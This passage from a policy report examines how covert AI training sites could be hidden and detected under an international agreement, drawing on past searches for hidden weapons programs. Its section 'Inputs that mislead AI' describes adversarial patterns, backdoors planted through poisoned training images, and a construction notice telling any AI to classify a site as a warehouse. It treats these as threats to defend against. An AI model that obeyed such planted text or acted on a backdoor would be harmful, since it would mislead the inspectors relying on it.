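rate of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If a covert project had as much research labor as a leading company but only 1 percent of its computing, it would progress about an eighth as fast. It would probably be slower still, because the AI systems doing its research would also need chips. A project that copies known methods needs far fewer experiments, so 290 days is a fairer guide for it.

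### Underground

A mine or tunnel hides chips and most of their supporting equipment from satellites. Some companies already use mines for ordinary data centers. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, describes one in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the records company Iron Mountain took over a limestone mine that had closed in the early 1950s. The air there stays at about 12°C all year, and a single road leads to the entrance.

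Cool rock around an underground AI site wouldn't absorb its heat for long. In 290 days, heat spreads only about five meters into rock, so the walls would warm up and the operator would have to send nearly all the heat outside in air or water. The outlet for that heat is probably the best trace of an underground site. A thermal satellite might detect a warm air shaft, though working mines also vent warm air.

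Digging an underground site also leaves evidence. A hall for 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square meters of floor, and excavating it to a height of five meters would produce about 1,000 truckloads of rock. The pile would stand out in an empty valley but look normal at a working mine, and an old mine may need little digging. Once the hall is finished, searchers can still watch the road for deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors are especially useful for underground sites, but the sensors have to be close by, and an operator may be able to dampen the vibrations.

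### Under the sea and in orbit

The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centers off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e in such facilities. They estimate that the chips and their supporting equipment would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

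Such a site would be hard to find once it was running. At a depth of 35 meters, even a slow current would spread the heat so widely that the surface warmed by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a sensor would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum. That would put the sensor inside the state's territorial waters, where ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

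Building it would be much more visible. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which take similar skills to build as the pods. The site would also need a heavy power cable from shore, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one. Searchers can follow those ships by satellite and look into any that switch off their tracking signals.

Sealed underwater pods would also be hard to repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many faults need someone to unplug a part or clean a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. In a two-year test by Microsoft, underwater servers failed about an eighth as often as those on land, but Teague and colleagues point out that the sealed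 atmosphere wouldn't prevent faults in the optical links between chips. The operator could install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to raise the pods, but satellites could photograph the ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

Orbit is a poor hiding place because a data center's solar panels have to face the sun and would be visible from the ground. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculates that a 5-gigawatt orbital data center would need panels about four kilometers on a side and would look almost as wide as the Moon. A covert project could be much smaller, but by the same method, even 10 megawatts would need a square of panels about 170 meters on a side. That is 280 times the panel area of a current Starlink satellite, and it would look about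 as bright as the brightest stars. A cluster of 100 H100e would need only about three times a Starlink satellite's panel area and might pass for a communications satellite, but its owner would still have to launch it on a rocket that other countries could track.

### Inside existing industry

Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to hide AI chips. Trucks already deliver equipment, workers already come and go, and little new construction is necessary. A factory may also have enough power and cooling, though searchers can compare its electricity use with its output. The project would also leave paperwork and witnesses. Someone has to install thousands of servers that the plant doesn't otherwise need, and the plant's regular workers may wonder about a new locked room.

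An ordinary data center is even better cover, because servers, chillers and guards all belong there. If a government put 10,000 H100s in a 100-megawatt data center, they would make up a tenth of the load, and nobody outside could distinguish them from the other servers. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with the sites on its public map. It says on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

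A covert run could also use chips that a state has declared. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip-hours that the declared jobs required and see whether any chip-hours are left over. The accounting would have to be very accurate, because at a declared site of 100,000 H100e, 5 percent of a year's computing is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to exceed the caps of 10^24 and 10^25. Inspectors would at least know where the chips are, and they could install meters or rerun some of the declared jobs to check the records.

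### Many small sites

A government could also spread its chips across many sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, one site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

Companies already train models across several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in more than one data center, using groups of 4,096 chips. Outside estimates put the number of groups at 12 to 19, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google's private network was fast enough for the groups to exchange updates at every training step. A covert project might have to use slower lines and exchange updates less often. The table shows the average speed each site would need to send full updates, at two bytes per parameter.

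| Time between exchanges | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 160 gigabits per second | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 4.4 |

With hourly exchanges, even the larger model would need only a good commercial fiber line. It is unclear how much the model's quality suffers when sites train separately for so long. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported good results in small experiments and expected the methods to work at large scale with a penalty a government could accept, but were unsure how far the field would get. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed low-bandwidth training as one of the trends that would decide how long today's enforcement methods last.

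Distributed training leaves a trace in the regular transfers between sites and gives searchers more sites to find. Suppose they had a 90 percent chance of finding one large site. Splitting it into 20 would make the project harder to detect only if searchers had less than an 11 percent chance of finding each small site, assuming independent chances. If the sites shared a builder or an equipment supplier, finding one might lead searchers to the rest.

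One promising countermeasure is to limit the outside connections of small clusters that owners declare, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. The chips in a 128-chip cluster could exchange data quickly with each other, but their outside link would be fast enough only for text answers, not for training updates. The limit would have to be strict, because clusters that exchange updates only hourly need little bandwidth. It would not affect undeclared clusters.

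### Chips hidden before an agreement

If an agreement tracked every new chip, no hidden site could grow after the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that searchers would then need to find hidden chips only once, at the start. That makes the first declaration extremely important, because a state that leaves chips out of it can use them for years.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are untraced, and they treat that number as an approximate maximum for the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month, or could be split across 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

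The number of untraced chips isn't a true maximum on how many a covert project could have. A chip counts as traced once the company that owns it is known, even if nobody knows where the chip is. A government could quietly take over chips from a known owner without changing the number of untraced chips.

Most traces of a hidden stock of chips would date from before the agreement, such as invoices, shipping records and satellite photographs of deliveries. A state that expected an agreement could start hiding chips during negotiations. Teague and colleagues note that a power cable laid before inspections began might never look suspicious. Other governments should therefore copy sales records and photograph likely sites before the talks get far. Later traces would come mainly from running the chips, which requires power, repairs and spare parts, so a stock left unused in a warehouse would leave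 almost none.

### Decoys and planted records

A state can also create false evidence. In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to hide that chips were gone. A government could instead make innocent buildings look like covert sites, so that inspectors waste visits on them.

Suppose ten buildings look the same from outside, only one contains AI chips, and the agreement allows three inspections a year. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 30 percent chance of finding the chips in the first year. An AI analyst could improve those odds by looking for whatever the decoys lack, such as heat, regular staff or deliveries of spare parts. The more of these a decoy has, the more it costs to run and the more people know about it.

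Decoys also make the state look guilty. An inspector who finds a large cooling plant attached to an empty hall will ask why anyone built it. Teague and colleagues argue similarly that a state would make other countries more suspicious if it closed an area of sea to fishing boats or put out devices that imitate the sound of machinery. An AI analyst should treat a known decoy as evidence about the state, even though it does little to help locate the real site.

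Planting false records costs less than building decoys. In the earlier invented example, company records linked half of the covert sites and 1 percent of the innocent ones to missing chips, which gave a likelihood ratio of 50. If someone planted false links to another 4 percent of innocent buildings, the records would still link half of the covert sites to missing chips, but they would also link five times as many innocent buildings, and the ratio would fall to 10. The probability that a building flagged by both the satellite screen and the company records was covert would then be 8 percent instead of 31 percent.

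A third country could also plant records to make an innocent state look guilty, perhaps to wreck an agreement it disliked. Analysts should therefore ask who could have created or changed each record. They should give much less weight to a document that turns up just as a dispute begins than to a foreign supplier's invoice copied years before anyone was under suspicion, which is hard to fake afterwards.

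More capable AI will probably make forgery easier. Forging consistent records used to take many skilled people, who had to invent employees, invoices and emails that agreed with each other. Scher and Thiergart cite a definition of the most serious hacking operations as those that take about 1,000 people several years. They warn that, once AI matches human experts, such operations might involve something more like 100,000 AIs. That many AIs could also forge records and remove most of the contradictions before an AI analyst saw them.

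### Inputs that mislead AI

Some deception targets the AI analyst itself. Someone with a copy of an image model can calculate which small changes to a picture would push the model toward a wrong answer, even if a person would hardly notice them. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In some laboratory tests, changing a single pixel made a model misidentify a small picture.

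A covert project usually can't edit another country's satellite images, so it would have to change what is on the ground. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses threats of this kind to AI that analyzes satellite images. It cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du et al., 2022), in which specially printed patterns on and around cars made a detector considerably worse at finding the cars in overhead images. Weather, light and the distance to the camera make such attacks harder, especially against satellites.

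Hiding a data center this way would probably be harder than hiding a car. The pattern would have to cover a much larger area and work in every season and from every angle. It might also fail against a model that the pattern's designers had never seen. A strange pattern on a roof could attract a human analyst's attention, and it wouldn't change what a thermal or radar image shows. The attack would be most dangerous to an agency that relied on one public model and had people look only at the buildings the model flagged.

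Attackers can also interfere with a model's training by slipping altered pictures into the data. The model may then learn to ignore any building that carries a certain mark while otherwise working normally. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this flaw, called a backdoor, because the mark doesn't appear in them. Researchers have studied backdoors in models trained on satellite images. People searching for data centers should take the risk seriously because they have so few training images that a few altered ones could affect the model. They can reduce the risk by checking where each image came from and by training a second model on separate data.

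Language models have a related weakness, because the documents they read can contain text intended to influence them. A construction notice might include a sentence telling any AI system to classify the project as a warehouse. A well-designed AI analyst treats that sentence as evidence, but models don't always distinguish evidence from instructions. Even harmless text can cause errors. In another study on He's list, from 2023, researchers added irrelevant sentences to simple mathematics problems, and the language models of the time solved far fewer of them. Current models are much better at mathematics, but an analyst that reads 28,000 notices a day has many chances to make a mistake, and overlooking a single notice may be enough for it to miss a covert project.

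Hidden instructions are risky for the project too. An ordinary builder has little reason to include instructions to an AI system in a construction notice, so finding one would be a strong reason to look closer. It wouldn't be proof, since some job applicants hide similar instructions in their résumés, and a contractor might do the same to win a tender. Subtler text, such as a dull, plausible description, would be safer for the project because it gives the analyst no reason to read on.

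Agencies can measure some of these risks by having a separate team try to fool the system with altered images and forged documents mixed in with real ones. The results would show how often known tricks work and whether a second model or a human reviewer catches them. They would be less useful for estimating how often a foreign government could fool the system with tricks it had spent years preparing.

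## What past searches for hidden weapons programs show

Governments have hidden weapons programs from foreign intelligence agencies, sometimes for more than a decade. No team of testers can match those governments' efforts at concealment, so the record of these searches is the best evidence on how a search for covert AI projects might go. When a search failed, the agencies may have lacked data, misread the data they had, or reached the right answer but failed to convince anyone. More capable AI would mainly help agencies avoid misreading data.

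| Program | Began | Came to light | What outsiders could see | What settled the matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet biological weapons (expanded program) | 1973–74 | October 1989 | Ordinary-looking biology institutes | A defector |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | Mid-1991 | A large plant with its own substation | A defector and inspectors |
| North Korea's enrichment hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | A renovated building with a blue roof | North Korea showed it to visitors |
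| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | Large excavations | An opposition group, then inspectors |
| Fordow, Iran | Between 2002 and 2007 | September 2009 | Tunnels into a mountain | Western intelligence, then inspectors |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | A plain, box-shaped building | Photographs from inside |
| China's silo field near Hami | About March 2021 | July 2021 | Rows of inflatable domes | Commercial satellite images |
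| Iraq's supposed programs in 2003 | Did not exist | – | Trucks and aluminum tubes | Searches after the invasion |

Any claim about what a stronger analyst would have done in these cases is counterfactual, and it is tempting to overstate because the important clue is easy to pick out once you know the answer.

### Evidence that analysts misread

Iraq's uranium program before 1991 is the clearest case of failed analysis. A uranium bomb needs uranium enriched to a high concentration of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. In 1982 Iraq began developing calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had used calutrons for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned them as slow and inefficient.

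In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the program, describe the main plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. It had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to power about 175,000 H100s. But the power arrived through an underground line, and the site had no air defenses or rows of fences. During the Gulf War in early 1991, American analysts thought the plant might make missiles or centrifuges, the more common enrichment machines. They learned how important it was by luck, when a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

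The first inspectors to reach Tarmiya could rule out missiles and centrifuges, but they couldn't determine what the site was for because Iraq had already removed the machinery. Then an electrical engineer defected and said he had worked on a huge calutron project. In late June, inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks fleeing a military compound with the missing equipment, and Iraq soon admitted to the program. Eight of a planned 70 calutrons had been running at Tarmiya when the war began. All 70 could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

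According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had assumed that satellites would reveal calutrons at an early stage because the technology is so large and uses so much power. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that the agencies had also discounted the possibility that Iraq would use calutrons at all. As a result, they didn't recognize the technology even though it was visible, as they had expected.

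A stronger analyst could plausibly have changed this result. The wartime research on calutrons was public, so an AI analyst could have listed them among Iraq's options and worked out what a calutron plant would look like. It might also have found the order that Iraq's state electricity company placed with a European foundry for enormous iron magnet cores, which were cast in a rough form that wouldn't arouse suspicion. But it would have needed access to the foundry's records and people willing to listen. Davis and Kay recall that some experts still found the idea hard to believe after inspectors began piecing it together. Experts might be similarly slow to suspect a covert AI project that used chips or training methods everyone considered obsolete.

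Analysis of video and satellite images worked well in finding China's missile silos. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, explains that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched the scenery in a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to satellite images. He found a training area where builders had covered new silos with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts. The domes protected the silos from the weather and hid them from satellites, but they were so distinctive that, within a month in 2021, outside researchers used them to find three more fields with room for 320 silos.

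An AI analyst could have searched for the domes faster, but the field near Hami was only about four months old when Korda found it, so the AI couldn't have found it much sooner. The find may also be less impressive than it looks. Good Authority, a political science site, argued at the time that the US military had probably long known about the silos, and reported speculation that China wanted people to see them. A covert AI project would have no such reason to use a conspicuous cover.

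### Programs that showed too little

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or produce biological weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat to develop them in secret. This network eventually had about 50 nominally civilian sites and 50,000 employees, and the military's own laboratories employed perhaps another 15,000. Around 15 percent of Biopreparat's work really was civilian, and equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. A foreign agency could have known the address of every site without knowing what went on inside. Similarly, an agency might know where an ordinary data center is without knowing that a forbidden training run is taking place there.

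Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. No one so well placed had defected in the program's previous 15 years or so, partly because most employees weren't officially told its purpose. At one institute with 4,200 staff, about 30 people were cleared to know that the work was for weapons, although one senior scientist later said that anybody could have guessed.

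This record is evidence against expecting large secrets to leak. If only 300 people in the whole network had known enough to expose it, one defector in 15 years would mean that each had about a 0.02 percent chance of defecting in a given year. That is a fifth of the lower leak rate assumed earlier for a small, carefully chosen AI team. The Soviet Union made leaving unusually hard, but a government running a covert AI project could also restrict travel.

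Western governments closed many of their intelligence desks for biological weapons after 1972. An AI analyst could have kept watching at little cost, and it might have noticed that talented biologists were joining institutes that published little. This would probably have sustained suspicion without settling whether a weapons program existed, since the analyst still couldn't have told from a photograph whether a fermenter was making vaccine or anthrax.

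North Korea hid a uranium enrichment hall at a site that foreign analysts were watching closely. In November 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon complex. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges. His hosts told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. The hall was inside a former fuel rod factory that Hecker had visited in 2008.

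North Korea had announced in September 2009 that it had successfully enriched uranium, and satellite images had shown the building's new blue roof. An AI analyst that connected these hints might have put the building on a list of suspected sites. But a new roof is a normal repair, and images of it could not show what was underneath, so even a better analyst would probably not have found the centrifuges without a source inside.

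### Tips from inside

The searches that succeeded in Iran and Syria also relied on more than satellite images. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Construction had started about two years earlier, and American agencies may already have been watching the site. By December, outside researchers had published satellite images of large underground halls that the builders had not yet buried. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003, before the plant had enriched any uranium.

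Iran put its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. A few days earlier, Iran had told the IAEA that it was building another plant, apparently because it had learned that Fordow had been discovered. Iran said the project dated from 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004. American officials said they had watched the site for several years. They needed that long partly because a tunnel can have many uses, and only the equipment that goes into it shows what the owner plans to use it for.

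Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. It added outer walls and a false roof to hide the reactor's shape, so the building looked like a plain box in satellite images. The best evidence came from photographs taken on the ground and inside the building, which showed that it closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian building in September 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

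An AI analyst might have flagged these three sites sooner, perhaps by a year or more at Natanz, where the excavation was huge. But the tunnel at Fordow and the box-like building around the Syrian reactor would still have hidden what was inside. Of the seven real programs in the table, five were discovered through people who had been inside or had obtained information from inside. Governments haven't fully explained how they identified Fordow. Only the Chinese silos, which were out in the open, became public mainly through images.

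### A correct answer that few believed

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American agencies reached a different explanation. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumors of a germ accident that October, and more detailed reports followed in early 1980. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and learned that the defense minister had visited the city.

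In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed the outbreak on an accident at the compound and found a "high probability" that the compound still housed an active biological weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons material but saw too little evidence to conclude that production was continuing.

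Many outside scientists weren't convinced, most prominently Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence. He distrusted the sources, most of whom had their information second-hand, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible." The U.S. government had also damaged its own credibility. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive program and, in the same passage, of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found that the evidence didn't support the toxin accusation, which gave him reason to doubt the accusation about the offensive program too.

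The biologist Matthew Meselson had found the Soviet explanation, tainted meat, plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he was able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria, and his team compared the victims' locations with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from a military compound, and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from there. American intelligence had said the same 14 years earlier.

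Two parts of this case suggest that a stronger analyst could have helped. The images of roadblocks sat in an archive for months before anyone looked for them, and an AI analyst that reviewed everything might have noticed them in the spring of 1979. Deaths also continued for almost two months, which seemed too long for inhaled anthrax, so American analysts wrongly assumed that some victims had eaten bad meat as well. Researchers had forgotten studies from the 1950s that found inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, but an AI analyst might have found those studies in an afternoon.

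Neither improvement would have given Meselson the autopsy samples or the victims' addresses. If an AI analyst identified a covert data center from secret intercepts, its finding would meet the same disbelief, and a past false accusation would deepen that disbelief.

### The weapons that weren't there

American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs because they were too confident in weak evidence. In October 2002, they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had chemical and biological weapons. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stocks of these weapons and no revived programs. Investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry published in 2005, examines the agencies' errors.

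Most of the nuclear case rested on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA dismissed the rockets as a probable cover story, and so treated evidence against its theory as a sign of Iraqi deception.

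The chemical weapons case against Iraq relied mainly on satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts saw more of them from March 2002 onward and concluded that Iraq was making new weapons. But the United States also began photographing the depots more often at that time. If a truck is at a depot one day in ten, monthly satellite pictures will show it about once a year, while daily pictures will show it about 36 times. The trucks may have been there for water supply or firefighting.

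Almost all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His story then influenced other judgments. Some chemical weapons analysts doubted their own evidence but reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological laboratories, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

A stronger analyst could have caught many of these errors, since the agencies already had the evidence against them in their files. It could have divided truck sightings by the number of photographs, compared the tubes with Iraq's rocket declaration, and traced the biological claims to a single person. It could also have flagged another informant's reports, which were still circulating because nobody had recalled them, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the informant a fabricator. Better analysis would have been most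 useful in this case, because it would have lowered the agencies' confidence in their conclusions.

It is much less certain that anyone would have acted on that. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but was outvoted. It still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The IAEA reached the right conclusion about the tubes before the war, after its inspectors returned to Iraq. Even perfect analysis couldn't have shown that Iraq had nothing. The WMD Commission notes that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to give up weapons, and that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of them.

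The commission also connects this false alarm to the earlier miss. Analysts had been badly surprised by the calutrons in 1991 and feared a second surprise, so they came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding. An agency that had just missed a covert AI project might overcorrect in the same way. An AI analyst trained on that agency's reports could pick up the same bias, because the assumption would be repeated thousands of times in them.

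### Programs missing from the list

A list of known cases doesn't show how often searches succeed, because it leaves out every program that nobody has found. Suppose searchers have found seven real programs like those in the table. With the same list of seven, they would have found 70 percent of all programs if three more remain hidden, but only a third if 14 do.

The average time to discovery is misleading because it leaves out programs that are still secret. The known programs stayed secret for between four months and about 15 years, but a program that started in 1990 and is still secret would have lasted longer than any of them. Several of the known programs were also discovered because of events that searchers couldn't arrange, such as a lost war, a defection and North Korea's decision to show off its centrifuges.

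Hecker warned in 2010 that North Korea might have a second plant of equal or greater size elsewhere, and that it would be hard to find because everyone had missed the one at Yongbyon. Outside researchers publicly identified a suspected second plant near Pyongyang in 2018. Even the Soviet program was only partly exposed. Russia never let Western experts into its main military biological laboratories, and it is still unclear what those laboratories have done since 1992.

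The public record also leaves out some successes, because an agency that finds a program may keep quiet to protect its sources or continue watching, as the United States possibly did with the Chinese silos. Most false alarms never lead to a public inquiry, so we can't infer much from the Iraq case about how common they are. The Arms Control Association reported that the WMD Commission considered American intelligence on Iran and North Korea not much better than it had been on Iraq.

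### How AI differs from weapons

Nuclear material leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to a laboratory, which can identify uranium in specks too small to see. At Natanz, such samples contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. At the Syrian site, inspectors found uranium particles in 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. A training run leaves no such residue. If a state removed its chips before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find heavy cooling equipment and thick power cables, but they couldn't take a sample that showed what the chips had computed.

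Removing the chips would also be easier than moving Iraq's calutrons. A single calutron magnet weighed more than 50 tons and was about 5.5 meters across, and satellites photographed Iraq burying, digging up and moving such parts. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. In such servers, 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tons without racks or packaging, about as much as three of those magnets, and would fit in perhaps ten ordinary trucks.

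After the inspectors found Iraq's calutrons, they could have the machines destroyed, and Iraq would have needed years to build more. Destroying a covert project's chips would stop further training, but not the use of a finished model that someone had already copied abroad. Biological weapons are a closer comparison in this respect, because anyone who keeps a small vial of bacteria can grow more.

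Searchers also have less time to find a covert AI project than a nuclear one. Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years without making a bomb, and inspectors reached Natanz more than two years into the project, before the site had enriched any uranium. A covert AI site could finish its training run within months of switching on. The physical signs to look for also change faster with AI. Calutrons from the 1940s were still a fair guide to what Iraq was building in the 1980s, but the size and power use of AI sites can change greatly in three years.

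Electricity use is the searchers' main advantage, but how much it helps depends on where an agreement sets its limit on computing hardware. Centrifuges use little power. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, which is high for centrifuges, the Yongbyon hall would have drawn only about 90 kilowatts. A site with 10,000 H100s draws more than 100 times as much, so it should be easier to find than most weapons laboratories. A site with 100 H100s, enough to break the strictest proposed cap, draws about as much as the Yongbyon centrifuges, which everyone missed.

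## How far better analysis can replace inspections

Only a visit revealed the centrifuges at Yongbyon, and a visit to a suspected AI site could show just as quickly whether covert training is happening there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI chips, rates physical inspection as usable today, with the strongest precedent of any method. But inspections take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously, and governments dislike admitting foreigners to sensitive buildings. An agreement would be easier to negotiate and run if an AI analyst could make most visits unnecessary.

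### What only a visit can settle

| Task | Remote analysis alone | Visit or equipment on site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a suspect building | Often enough for large sites, rarely for small ones | Too slow for searching a country |
| Identifying it as an AI site | Can make it likely | Inspectors open the racks and count the chips |
| Establishing what the chips do | Little beyond whether the site is running | Meters, records and repeat runs of declared jobs |
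| Proving it to others | Images and trade records that others can check | Several countries' inspectors see the same chips |

Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for checking another country's clusters down to 100 H100e, a size for which they give satellites no rating. An inspector on site will recognize 100 chips, but inspectors first need to know where to go, and remote analysis often can't locate a site that small.

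Even when analysts know where a site is, images taken from outside can't show which model it is training, or whether it is only running an old one for customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations without the other's cooperation. An informant or a hacked computer might reveal those details, but the parties to an agreement can't count on having either.

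With the operator's cooperation, inspectors could learn much more through compute accounting, which compares the chips' total work with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the chips used more power or time than the declared jobs should have needed, they may also have been doing undeclared work.

Much of this equipment isn't ready. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts disagree about whether devices built into AI hardware could ever let rival states check each other. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it's impossible.

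If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, Scher and colleagues' fallback is to require the operator to switch them off. Thermal images could then help check that the whole site stayed off.

### Seven visits instead of 30,000

In the earlier example of an invented country, 3 of 30,000 candidate buildings are covert sites, and a satellite screen flags 90 percent of the covert sites and 1 percent of the other buildings. Suppose the AI analyst has a second source that catches 80 percent of covert sites and wrongly flags 1.6 percent of the rest. If the sources are independent, the buildings that both sources flag will include, on average, 2.2 covert sites and 4.8 other buildings. Inspectors then have about 7 buildings to visit instead of 30,000.

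But each covert site has only a 72 percent chance of appearing on both lists (0.9 × 0.8). The chance that at least one of the three escapes is therefore

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

With the same numbers, the chance of finding at least one covert training run is 98 percent. That would be excellent for a government that wants to expose cheating, but poor for one that needs to stop every covert run.

Inspectors could miss fewer sites by visiting more buildings. The last column of the table assumes 20 visits a year, the most challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows in any one country.

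| Buildings visited | Number | Chance of missing at least one covert site | Time at 20 visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both sources | 7 | 63% | 4 months |
| Flagged by the satellite screen | 303 | 27% | 15 years |
| Flagged by either source | 778 | 6% | 39 years |
| All | 30,000 | 0% | 1,500 years |

A better analyst would reduce the number of visits more easily than the number of misses. If it halved both sources' false alarm rates, inspectors would have about 3 buildings to visit instead of 7. If it halved both miss rates instead, the chance of missing at least one covert site would still be 37 percent. Halving the false alarm rates is probably also easier than halving the miss rates. An innocent warehouse has customers, deliveries and a history, so an analyst can usually clear it by finding more records, but further searching would not reveal a covert site that was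 missed because it left no records.

These figures assume that the three sites escape detection independently. If one government hid them all in the same way, the chance of missing all three could be as high as 28 percent, rather than 2 percent.

### What random inspections add

Inspectors could spend the other 13 of their 20 visits on buildings chosen at random. If they chose from the whole country, a covert site that had escaped the screens would have a 0.04 percent chance of a visit each year. It would be much better to choose from the 296 buildings that the satellite screen flagged but the second source didn't. On average, about two thirds of the missed covert sites would be in this group, and each would have a 4 percent chance of a visit each year, or 36 percent over ten years.

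Even a small chance of a random inspection makes cheating riskier, because a government can't be sure that a building that passes the known checks won't be inspected. But random inspections are a poor way to show that a country has no covert sites. If inspectors visited 300 random unflagged buildings and found nothing, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 percent of such buildings were covert sites, which would still allow for almost 300 of them.

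Random checks work far better on declared chips than on buildings. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. This small sample is enough because 1 in 100 chips is missing, whereas only 1 in 10,000 buildings is covert. But the check can't reveal chips that the country never declared.

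### How the proposals divide the work

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six include challenge inspections and six include satellites. Only two list intercepted communications, though Scher and colleagues' definition of national technical means also covers such intercepts. Two of the eight list no method for detecting hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if an agreement can't find hidden sites, it monitors only the chips that states choose to show.

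The four most detailed proposals all use national technical means, but none relies on them alone.

| Proposal | Role of national technical means | Other main methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
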